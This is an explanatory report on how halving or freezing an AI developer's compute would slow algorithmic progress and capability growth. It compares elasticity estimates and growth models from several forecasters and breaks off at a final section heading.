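# How Cutting an AI Developer's Compute Slows Algorithmic Progress and Capability Growth

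## What an AI developer uses compute for, and what a cut takes away

Compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it to serve customers and to make better models. Better models come partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, which researchers find largely by testing ideas on the same chips. A developer that loses compute therefore has less to train with and, after a while, worse methods than it would otherwise have had. Researchers disagree about how much worse those methods would be, and so about how much a cut would delay a given level of capability.

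*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow the improvement of AI models. Days later, Anthropic published figures on how it uses its compute, giving as one reason that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can count chips and meter electricity, but they have no comparable way to count a laboratory's ideas. Caps on research compute are now among the policies under discussion.

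### What development compute is for

Development compute, which many sources call R&D compute, is all the compute a developer uses except what serves its customers. Much of it is experiment compute, which is used to test ideas. For example, a researcher who suspects that a different network design or cleaner training text would help can train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at larger sizes before the company uses the idea in an expensive run. Company accounts seldom separate experiment compute from related uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, group it with generating synthetic data (training material that AI models write) and training models that the company never releases.

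Developers also use compute to run AI researchers, which are copies of their own models that write code, launch tests and read the results. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips, so a cut in compute can remove part of the research staff along with the experiments.

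The rest goes to training frontier models, the most capable ones a developer can make. The final training run produces the model that the company releases, and it uses many chips at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

Serving customers means running a finished model to answer their requests, which the industry calls inference. The chips do much the same work when Claude answers a customer as when it acts as an AI researcher, such as by debugging an Anthropic experiment. The developer gets revenue from the customer and a better future model from the experiment.

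### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI has shifted its compute spending towards serving customers. Epoch AI estimates, from figures seen by investors and then journalists, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. The split was roughly even in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spends a larger share on development. In its filing for a stock market listing, it reported spending $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to development, with an estimated share of less than a third going to serving customers.

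Final training runs take a surprisingly small share of development spending. Denain and Wu put it at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6 and 12.3 percent for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose listings disclosed what they spent. The final runs' share of the calculations performed is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, since jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one family of video models, without which it falls to about 12 percent. But a developer would have to be very different from these three to spend most of its development budget on final training.

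The size of a released model's training run is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into developing it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's development spending was rising from about $5 billion a year toward a projected $9 billion.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and gives one week of the company's own figures. From 13 to 20 July 2026, AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of its development compute and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This suggests that running AI researchers still took a small share of development compute, even at a company that relied on them heavily. But the 12 percent is only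 a rough guide to how much compute they used, and one week in July may not resemble the weeks before a large training run.

All of these budgets are growing very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That is about fourfold growth a year, while OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Computing capacity can grow faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Any cut would therefore apply to a budget that was about to multiply, so it matters whether "half the compute" means half of what a developer has now or half of what it would have had.

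### Software efficiency and effective training compute

To compare the loss of methods with the loss of training compute, researchers express the value of a better method as the amount of training compute it saves.

Software efficiency, written S, is how much capability a unit of training compute buys with current methods, relative to a base year. If this year's methods reach last year's level of capability on half the compute, S has doubled. Algorithmic progress is the growth of S over time. The name is a little misleading, because better training data raises S just as a better algorithm does. Multiplying S by the training compute a developer actually uses, C, gives effective training compute:

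E = S × C

E then serves as a single measure of a model's capability level. Suppose S is 1 in the base year and a developer trains on 100 units of compute, so E is 100. A year later, its researchers have doubled S. Training on 100 units now gives an E of 200, which would have taken 200 units with the old methods. If the developer has lost half its compute and can train on only 50 units, E is 2 × 50 = 100, the same capability level as the year before.

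The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one, but this is not true of many improvements. The benefit of a scale-dependent improvement grows with the size of the run and may not show up at all in a small test.

### How fast software efficiency has grown

Researchers commonly measure algorithmic progress in two ways. One is to track how the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a certain test score, falls from year to year. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates the scores of many AI systems to their training compute and release dates. Both methods need training compute figures that developers often keep secret, and both rely on tests that soon become too easy for models.

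For some time the standard figure came from a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, so S grew about 2.8 times a year. In 2025 Amodei guessed about 4 times a year. Newer estimates are higher, with far wider margins of error. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects published figures for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The essay's best guess, which includes later training stages, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

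The interval is that wide because of real problems with the data. The author concedes that one of his papers treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate. A simpler comparison gives a more modest rate of 2 to 5 times a year. It compares GPT-3 with the open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

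It is also unclear what the estimates count as progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on large language models, argues that the familiar rates are misleading. It estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or around 30 percent a year, excluding the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. It attributes much of the rest to better data, or to engineering that kept ever larger clusters of chips busy, which an outside observer would already have counted as growth in compute. The essay checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost seven years later. Its author roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering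 and 8 to data. Without the hardware, the gain is a hundredfold in seven years, or a little under a doubling each year. He is guessing at the split and says he is no expert, but the total is hard to reconcile with tenfold progress every year at that scale.

Scale-dependence may explain part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments both essays discuss, trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, though that figure is unreliable because it lies some five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the advantage does keep growing with scale, a developer that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only made its runs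 bigger would appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without discovering anything further. If S depends partly on the size of training runs in this way, a developer with smaller runs loses some of S immediately, even if its researchers miss no discoveries.

The latest evidence concerns capability more than efficiency. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which suggests that the cause was software. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted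 most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

"Several times a year" is probably as precise as the evidence allows for S.

### From lost compute to a weaker model

Suppose a developer loses half its development compute overnight and spreads the loss evenly across its uses. The next training run is half the size it would have been, so E for the next model is also halved.

The loss from running fewer or smaller experiments takes longer to appear. Researchers keep what they already know, so S does not fall, but they must either leave some ideas untried or test them all at a smaller scale and learn less about how each behaves in a full-sized model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes compute and researchers as inputs that limit each other, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useful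 only when researchers have experiments worth running. So with the same people and half the chips, the developer finds fewer improvements, and S rises more slowly than it would have.

Algorithmic improvements multiply together. Amodei has described most of them as small, worth perhaps 1.2 times each, with an occasional 2 and, rarely, a 10. A developer that would normally find six of the small ones in a year would raise S from 1 to about 3, and a run on 100 units would give an E of about 300. If the developer finds only four because of the cut, S reaches about 2.1, and a run on 50 units gives an E of about 104. E is then lower by a factor of about 2.9, which is the factor of 2 from the smaller run multiplied by the factor of 1.44 from the two missing improvements.

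After a second year like the first, the loss from the smaller run is still a factor of 2, while the software loss from missed discoveries is a factor of about 2.1. The software loss starts at zero and grows over time, but it may have a limit, because missed improvements may be easier to find later than entirely new ones.

The figure of two in six is invented. The real figure depends on the compute elasticity, which is the percentage by which research effort changes when experiment compute changes by one percent and labour stays fixed. Most of the disagreement about compute cuts is about the value of this elasticity. The share of S that comes from sources a compute cut does not affect also matters. A developer that loses half its chips can still buy training data from human experts, but it cannot generate as much synthetic data.

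### A drop, a freeze and slower growth

"Halving a developer's compute" can refer to quite different events. In the table, the developer's compute starts at an index value of 100 and would grow fourfold a year without a cut, the rate at which Anthropic's spending has recently grown.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| One-off halving, then growth at the old rate | 50 | 200 | 800 |
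| Halving, then a freeze | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No drop, but growth slows to twofold a year | 100 | 200 | 400 |

A one-off halving of compute sets a developer back by only the time its compute takes to double. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so the developer returns to its old level in six months and stays that far behind its original path. With threefold growth, the lag is between seven and eight months. These delays are in compute alone, and the delay in capability has to be calculated separately.

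During a freeze, the gap between the compute a developer has and the compute it would have had keeps widening. After two years, the developer has one thirty-second as much as it would have had without the freeze.

Slower growth takes no compute away on the first day. After a year it leaves the developer with 200 units, the same as the one-off halving, and after two years with half as much as the halving would. Growth can also slow without any policy. The leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and their share has been rising. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A developer's compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply for long, and once its share stops rising, its growth has to fall to roughly the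 same rate as the world's.

### Cutting the whole budget or only the experiments

The effect of a cut also depends on which compute it applies to. A developer that loses half of its total compute can choose where the loss falls, and it can protect research by serving fewer customers. In 2024, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute, including $5 billion on development. Halving the total would have left $3.4 billion. If OpenAI had spread the loss evenly, development would have fallen to $2.5 billion. If it had stopped serving customers and moved every remaining chip to development, it would have lost only about a third of its development compute. In 2025, when the split was even, the same choice would in theory have let it lose half its compute without reducing development compute.

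No company would go that far, since customers pay for much of the compute and investors fund the rest partly because of that revenue. Some customers also reach Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and a developer may have no power to turn that capacity over to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes this limit and estimates that such capacity made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Still, a company facing a temporary cut could ration its customers' use for some months, and research might then lose a much smaller percentage of its compute than the company loses overall.

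If only development compute is cut, a developer can't escape the effects that way, but it can still protect its final training runs by cutting its other development work more deeply. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. If it had lost half of its $5 billion for development compute but kept those runs at full size, spending on everything else would have fallen from $4.5 billion to $2 billion, a cut of 56 percent. The next model would have come out at full strength, but the models after it would have been weaker.

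A limit on experiments alone would work the same way, and it would isolate the effect on algorithmic progress. The next training run would stay at full size, so E would fall behind only as much as S does. The developer might put the chips it can no longer use for experiments into a larger training run, which would make its next model more capable while its methods fell behind.

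## The view that halving experiment compute slows algorithmic progress by about a quarter

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, both put the compute elasticity at about 0.4 to 0.5. If they are right, a developer that lost half its experiment compute but kept all its researchers would see its algorithmic progress slow by about a quarter.

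### Why research falls by less than compute

The case for a loss this small starts from how researchers use their time and chips. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a background paper for the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a typical month at a leading developer. Most of the compute goes into one large training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team completes about one small training run a week and uses even smaller runs in between to find bugs in its code. While one team writes code or studies its results, another uses the chips.

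Researchers need time to write code, read results and decide what to try next, and extra chips do little to shorten this work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving a team all of its company's compute, rather than a fifth, would make it work only about 1.5 times as fast.

The same applies in reverse when teams lose compute. They first give up the experiments they expected least from, so they keep the more valuable half. They also plan the remaining experiments more carefully, since a wasted run now uses a larger share of their compute. They can check the code for bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as its result is clear, or test several changes at once. Developers seem to have room to save compute in these ways. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching, so a run that goes wrong in the evening can occupy its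 chips until morning.

But these savings take researchers' time and get harder to find. A developer whose compute is halved a second time has already dropped its weakest ideas and fixed its most obvious waste.

### The Cobb-Douglas form

Greenblatt describes this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economics formula for how two inputs combine. The AI Futures Project uses the function to approximate a more complicated formula of its own.

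research effort = labour<sup>1−α</sup> × compute<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α is the compute elasticity. Halving compute would halve research effort if α were 1 and leave it unchanged if α were 0.

Labour here means how fast a fixed staff works, rather than how many people there are. Greenblatt explains the reasoning in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 essay about an Anthropic model. If everyone at a company worked X times as fast and had X times the experiment compute, the company would get through its research X times as fast, so the two exponents add up to one. Hiring X times as many people would achieve less, because some would duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Having X times as many chips is also not quite as good as having chips that run X times as fast, but Greenblatt doubts that the difference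 matters much in practice.

The formula builds in diminishing returns. With α at 0.45, cutting a developer's experiment compute from 100 units to 50 lowers its research effort to 73 percent of the original level, a loss of 27 percentage points. Cutting it again to 25 units lowers research effort to 54 percent, a further loss of almost 20 points, even though the second cut is half as large.

α can also be understood as an exchange rate between compute and researcher speed. At an α of 0.45, doubling a company's compute helps as much as making all its researchers 1.76 times as fast. If a manager thinks doubling compute would help as much as making them 1.6 times as fast, that implies an α of 0.40. An answer of 1.35 times implies 0.30.

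### Where the numbers come from

Greenblatt gave one estimate while criticising Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which argues that the most important algorithmic advances depend on large amounts of compute. He rejected much of the argument but agreed that losing compute would slow research substantially. With the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute, he expected algorithmic progress to be about half as fast, which corresponds to an α of 0.43. In the 2026 essay he used exponents of 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour, but he also called a compute exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 "somewhat plausible".

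These are one person's judgements. Greenblatt checked the first of them against the numbers behind *AI 2027*, which came partly from two informal polls.

In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. About a quarter expected it to go less than 20 percent faster, and 37 percent expected it to go more than twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median speedup between 1.2x and 2x, toward the upper end.

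The other poll, on Slack, collected six answers from AI safety researchers to each of two questions. The median answers were that research would go 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Answers to the second question ranged from 0.2 to 1. Two of those six answers came from one respondent, who expected a tenfold cut to halve the speed of empirical research and leave theoretical research unaffected.

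Researchers at leading developers probably depend on compute more than either group does. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore used their judgement to lower the 0.6 to 0.4 for those developers, which makes α 0.40.

The 0.43 that Greenblatt took from *AI 2027* comes from a later step in the same calculation, so it is not a second piece of evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much faster research would go if every researcher worked 30 times as fast on the same chips. Each hour of work would then have a thirtieth of the compute, so they extended their estimate from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one and got 22 percent of normal speed. Thirty times 22 percent is about a sevenfold gain, which implies an α of 0.43. But the formula in their footnote gives 26 percent, which makes the gain nearly eightfold and α 0.40 again. The error makes little difference for a halving.

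The AI Futures Project's later forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), assumes that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. The project says interviews and surveys of AI researchers informed this figure. The figure matches the *AI 2027* estimate, since 2.5 is 1 divided by 0.4, but the agreement should add little confidence because Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both. The project also warns that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

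Converting every answer into an exponent makes them easier to compare:

| Source of the estimate | Change in compute | Speed of research | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll, 185 answers | Ten times as much | 1.2 to 2 times | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Slack poll, six answers | Ten times as much | 1.18 times | 0.07 |
| Slack poll, six answers | A tenth | 0.6 times | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, adjusted for leading developers | A tenth | 0.4 times | 0.40 |
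| AI Futures Project | Ten times as much | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| Greenblatt | A fifth | 0.5 times | 0.43 |

None of the unadjusted polls gives an α as high as 0.4. The Slack answers about losing compute give 0.22, which means that halving compute would slow progress by only 14 percent. A large part of the "quarter" therefore comes from the adjustment for leading developers. Adjusting upward is sensible, since a theorist needs few chips and a researcher who trains models needs many, but nobody asked enough people at leading developers to know how large the adjustment should be. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the polls informal and say only that they are "better than nothing".

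They also argue against putting α much higher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a version of their company where everybody was as good as its best people with one where everybody was as good as its median employee. The median of eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times as fast with the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland take this as a sign that the quality of researchers matters a great deal even when compute is fixed, and add that developers pay their top researchers very highly.

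The survey shows that talent matters, but it provides little evidence about how much progress a company with a given staff would lose if it lost chips. Better researchers may get more out of each experiment, and a company full of them could still lose half its progress if it lost half its experiments. In the AI Futures Project's own model, researchers' skill at choosing experiments multiplies the value of whatever experiments the company can run.

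### What a halving does

When experiment compute falls by a factor of k and labour stays the same, a given improvement in software efficiency takes k<sup>α</sup> times as long. The table includes α values of 0.3 and 0.7, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible.

| α | Time for the same gain after a halving | Fall in the rate of progress | Time after a fivefold cut | Time after a tenfold cut |
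|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.23 times | 19% | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.40 | 1.32 times | 24% | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.45 | 1.37 times | 27% | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.50 | 1.41 times | 29% | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.70 | 1.62 times | 38% | 3.1 times | 5.0 times |

For the values of α that Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project favour, a developer with half the experiment compute takes 16 to 17 months to find a year's worth of improvements. The developer in the earlier example would have found six improvements in a year, each multiplying S by 1.2. With α at 0.45, it finds between four and five, and S rises from 1 to about 2.2 instead of 3. If this continues for a second year, S reaches about 5 instead of 9. In practice the gap would be somewhat narrower, because the slower developer has more of the easy improvements left.

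The estimate of about a quarter applies to a one-off halving, after which compute grows at the rate it would have anyway. Research effort then stays about 27 percent below its old path. If a two-year freeze follows the halving, the developer ends up with a thirty-second of the compute it would have had and, with the same α, research effort falls to about a fifth of what it would have been.

### Why the loss is larger when AI does the research

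These numbers assume human researchers, who can keep working when the company loses chips. Once AI does all the research, a compute cut reduces research labor as well as experiments, and Greenblatt expects a fivefold cut to slow algorithmic progress about 3.5-fold instead of twofold.

Greenblatt's calculation uses exponents of 0.5 for both labour and compute. With a fifth of the experiment compute, research slows by a factor of 5<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.24. The company can also run only a fifth as many AI researchers, though each still thinks as quickly and as well as before. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so losing four-fifths of them slows research less than slowing them all down fivefold would. He accounts for this with a further exponent of 0.5. The loss of labour then slows research by a factor of 5<sup>0.5 × 0.5</sup>, or 1.50, and the two factors multiply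 to about 3.3.

He rounds this up to 3.5 because he thinks experiment compute may matter more once AI does the research, and because a shortage of chips might also make each AI researcher slower or less capable.

The *AI 2027* numbers give the same combined exponent as Greenblatt's calculation, 0.75. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 30 times as many AI researchers would speed up progress about threefold, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6. That implies an exponent of 0.32 for AI researchers, which is added to the 0.43 for experiment compute. Halving both inputs then makes the same gain take 1.68 times as long, so progress slows by about 40 percent instead of a quarter.

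Interviews with people at AI companies provide a rough check. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews with five AI researchers. The researchers imagined replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times the labour. They expected compute for experiments to hold progress back, and estimated that AI would improve about 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double that to about 10 for software alone, because AI progress also comes from bigger training runs, which would not speed up. Greenblatt's exponents give about 13 for the same scenario, which is reasonably close, but with so few interviews and such a wide range of answers, quite different exponents would also fit.

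Developers today are somewhere between the two cases. In the July week that Anthropic reported on, AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its development compute. If its development compute had been halved, Anthropic could have kept all of that research going by cutting everything else by 57 percent. It would have lost no AI researchers, but each would have had fewer chips for experiments.

Greenblatt notes that the loss might be smaller if research depends mainly on data from outside the company, such as work by human experts, because compute would then matter less. He doubts that this changes the estimate much, since a developer with more compute can also collect outside data faster by serving more users and running more AI systems to gather it.

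### Large cuts and long ones

If α is constant and a tenfold cut in compute makes research 2.5 times slower, a tenfold increase makes it 2.5 times faster. But in the Slack respondents' median answers, a tenfold cut slowed research by a factor of 1.67, while a tenfold increase sped it up by a factor of only 1.18. Six answers are too few to establish that the effects differ, though compute plausibly becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. The exponent α would then be higher for a deep cut than for a shallow one.

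Greenblatt accepts part of this. In the essay for Redwood Research, he relies on the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold and says it could look quite different when inputs change by orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo and Lifland were willing to extend their poll results to a thirtyfold cut but not to a hundredfold one. Researchers who use the AI Futures Project's model have also acknowledged that a tenfold cut today may be large enough to change α.

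The estimate for a halving is safer than one for a deeper cut, because formulas that disagree about deep cuts give similar answers for shallow ones. Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, meaning that researchers can make up for lost compute fairly easily. Suppose the true figure is 0.7 and α is 0.45 before the cut. A halving then reduces research effort by 29 percent, rather than the 27 percent that Cobb-Douglas gives. For a cut of this size, the value of α matters far more than the choice of formula. The formulas differ much more after a tenfold cut, with research going 3.7 times slower rather than 2.8.

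How long the cut lasts may also matter. Poll respondents estimated how much slower their current research would go, and most probably imagined continuing with similar projects. Over several years, a developer could hire more people or move them to problems that need fewer chips. The AI Futures Project expects companies with a great deal of AI labour to shift to such problems, though its model doesn't include this shift. If human researchers can do the same, the loss from a long cut would shrink over time.

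The slowdown could also grow over time. Researchers learn which ideas are worth testing partly by running experiments, and what they have learned goes out of date as models change. A team that runs half as many experiments for three years may get worse at choosing them, and so slow down more than the polls suggest. Nobody has estimated the size of either effect, so the figure of a quarter is more reliable for the first months after a cut than for later years.

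## The view that progress rises and falls in proportion to compute growth

Over several years, how fast a developer's compute grows may matter more than how much it has at any one time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that capability growth is proportional to compute growth, so if a developer's compute grows half as fast, its models improve half as fast.

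Halving a growth rate doubles the time that each doubling takes, so compute that was growing fourfold a year would grow twofold.

### Why steady progress needs growing compute

Whitfill and colleagues take a rule that economists use for research in general and apply it to software efficiency:

dS/dt ∝ S<sup>1−β</sup> × (experiment compute)<sup>α</sup>

The left side is the rate at which S rises at a given moment, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The paper writes A for software efficiency and λ for α. The exponent α has the same role as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, but experiment compute is now the only input to research, with no term for labour.

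β is the difficulty parameter, which sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides of the rule by S gives the percentage growth of S, which is proportional to (experiment compute)<sup>α</sup> / S<sup>β</sup>. Suppose a developer doubles S and keeps the same chips. If β is 1, S then grows half as fast in percentage terms, and if β is 0.5, growth slows by 29 percent. With a β of zero, old discoveries would not make new ones any harder, and the same chips would produce the same percentage improvement every year.

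For any β above zero, a developer needs more and more experiment compute just to keep S growing at a constant percentage rate. If compute does grow steadily, S settles into a pace at which S<sup>β</sup> rises exactly as fast as (experiment compute)<sup>α</sup>. The long-run result is:

growth rate of S = (α/β) × growth rate of experiment compute

The paper borrows an estimate of about 0.95 for α/β at OpenAI. At that value, S would grow about 3.7-fold a year if experiment compute grew fourfold a year, and about 1.9-fold if it grew twofold.

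α determines how much progress slows just after a cut, but the pace that a given rate of compute growth can sustain depends only on α/β. An α of 0.45 with a β of 0.47 therefore gives practically the same long-run pace as 0.95 with 1, so this view is compatible with Greenblatt's estimate that halving compute slows research by about a quarter.

### From better methods to longer tasks

The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR gives a model a large set of software tasks, fits a curve to its chance of success at each length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 or 80 percent, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster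 than a person would.

METR originally estimated, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that time horizons had been doubling every 218 days, or about seven months. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's development compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates and found that it had also grown exponentially since 2018. They infer that time horizon is a power law of effective training compute, so each doubling of that compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. They estimate the exponent at 0.454, which means effective training compute has to grow about 4.6-fold to double the horizon.

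E is S times training compute. If training and experiment compute both grow half as fast, S also grows half as fast, and so do E and the time horizon. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every fourteen months.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model, with labour counting for about two-thirds of research effort and experiment compute for one-third. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. If the company also hired more slowly, which is plausible because the same investors pay for staff and compute, the fall would be closer to 50 percent.

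The two results are close mainly because training runs grow with compute whatever researchers do. The paper does not separate the loss of methods from the loss of training compute, but its figures can be used to estimate each roughly. When compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, the growth of S falls by only about 30 percent, and slower growth in training runs accounts for about three-quarters of the total loss. So even on this view, once labour is included, algorithmic progress is a good deal less sensitive to compute than capability is.

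### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so S is roughly constant and only training compute varies. If the power law holds, a plot of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

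Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the biggest ones with too little data for their size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's training compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model, and the R² rose to 0.949.

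The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it supports only the link from training compute to time horizon. Because the models share their methods, the fit can't show whether more experiments lead to better methods, the part of the argument that matters most for algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other theories would fit the same lines and do not treat the test as decisive.

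The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Time horizons have grown faster than larger training runs alone would explain, and attributing the rest to S implies that S grows about 3.5-fold a year. The 95 percent interval is wide, from about 1.9 to 37, so the estimate is consistent with almost every other one.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A power law that holds across short tasks may give the wrong slope for long ones.

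### What a one-off halving costs

Whitfill and colleagues do not work out what happens if a developer's compute halves once and then grows at its old rate, but their equation implies that in the long run both compute and capability would be one compute doubling time behind where they would have been without the cut. That delay is six months if compute grows fourfold a year and about seven and a half months if it grows threefold.

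With fourfold growth, the developer takes six months to regain its old level of compute. It keeps finding improvements in that time, so its methods are at first less than six months behind. The effect of these improvements matters less as S grows.

The values of α and β do not affect the final delay. A low α makes the slowdown after the cut milder but longer. The table assumes that compute grows fourfold a year and that S was growing at its long-run pace before the cut.

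| Time since the halving | Delay in S if α is 1 | Delay in S if α is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 1 year | 4.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 2 years | 5.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 3 years | 5.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 5 years | 6.0 months | 5.7 months |

Whitfill and colleagues treat this adjustment as fast, with a half-life of months. That is right if α is near 1, which gives a half-life of six months. If α is 0.45, the half-life is about thirteen months, and a developer could go through several generations of models before the full delay appeared.

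Training runs fall six months behind immediately, and S falls behind by the same amount gradually. A developer whose methods and training compute are both six months late is six months behind overall, not a year. If its human staff keeps growing on the old schedule, with labour weighted as in the paper's appendix, the final delay is a little over five months.

### What a freeze does

If compute stops growing, the growth rate of S also falls to zero in the long run, but only slowly. Under the equation, researchers still run experiments and find improvements, but each improvement raises S by a smaller percentage than the last.

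The calculation is easiest when α and β are both 1. Experiments then add the same absolute amount to S every year. If S was growing fourfold a year before the freeze, its first doubling takes about nine months instead of six, the second takes seventeen months, and the third takes almost three years. The table starts with S at 1 and compares this case with one where both parameters are 0.45.

| Time since the freeze | S without a freeze | S if α and β are 1 | S if α and β are 0.45 |
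|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 16 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 3 years | 64 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Training runs also stop growing, so all further gains in capability have to come from S. With both parameters at 1 and the paper's exponent of 0.454, the time horizon would roughly double over three years, compared with more than fortyfold growth without the freeze.

The values of α and β matter here even when their ratio stays the same. After three years, the developer with the lower values has twice the software efficiency of the other. The rule of proportionality is therefore a poor guide to a freeze, and forecasters need to know α and β separately, though nobody has measured either well.

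### Why compute growth may slow without a cap

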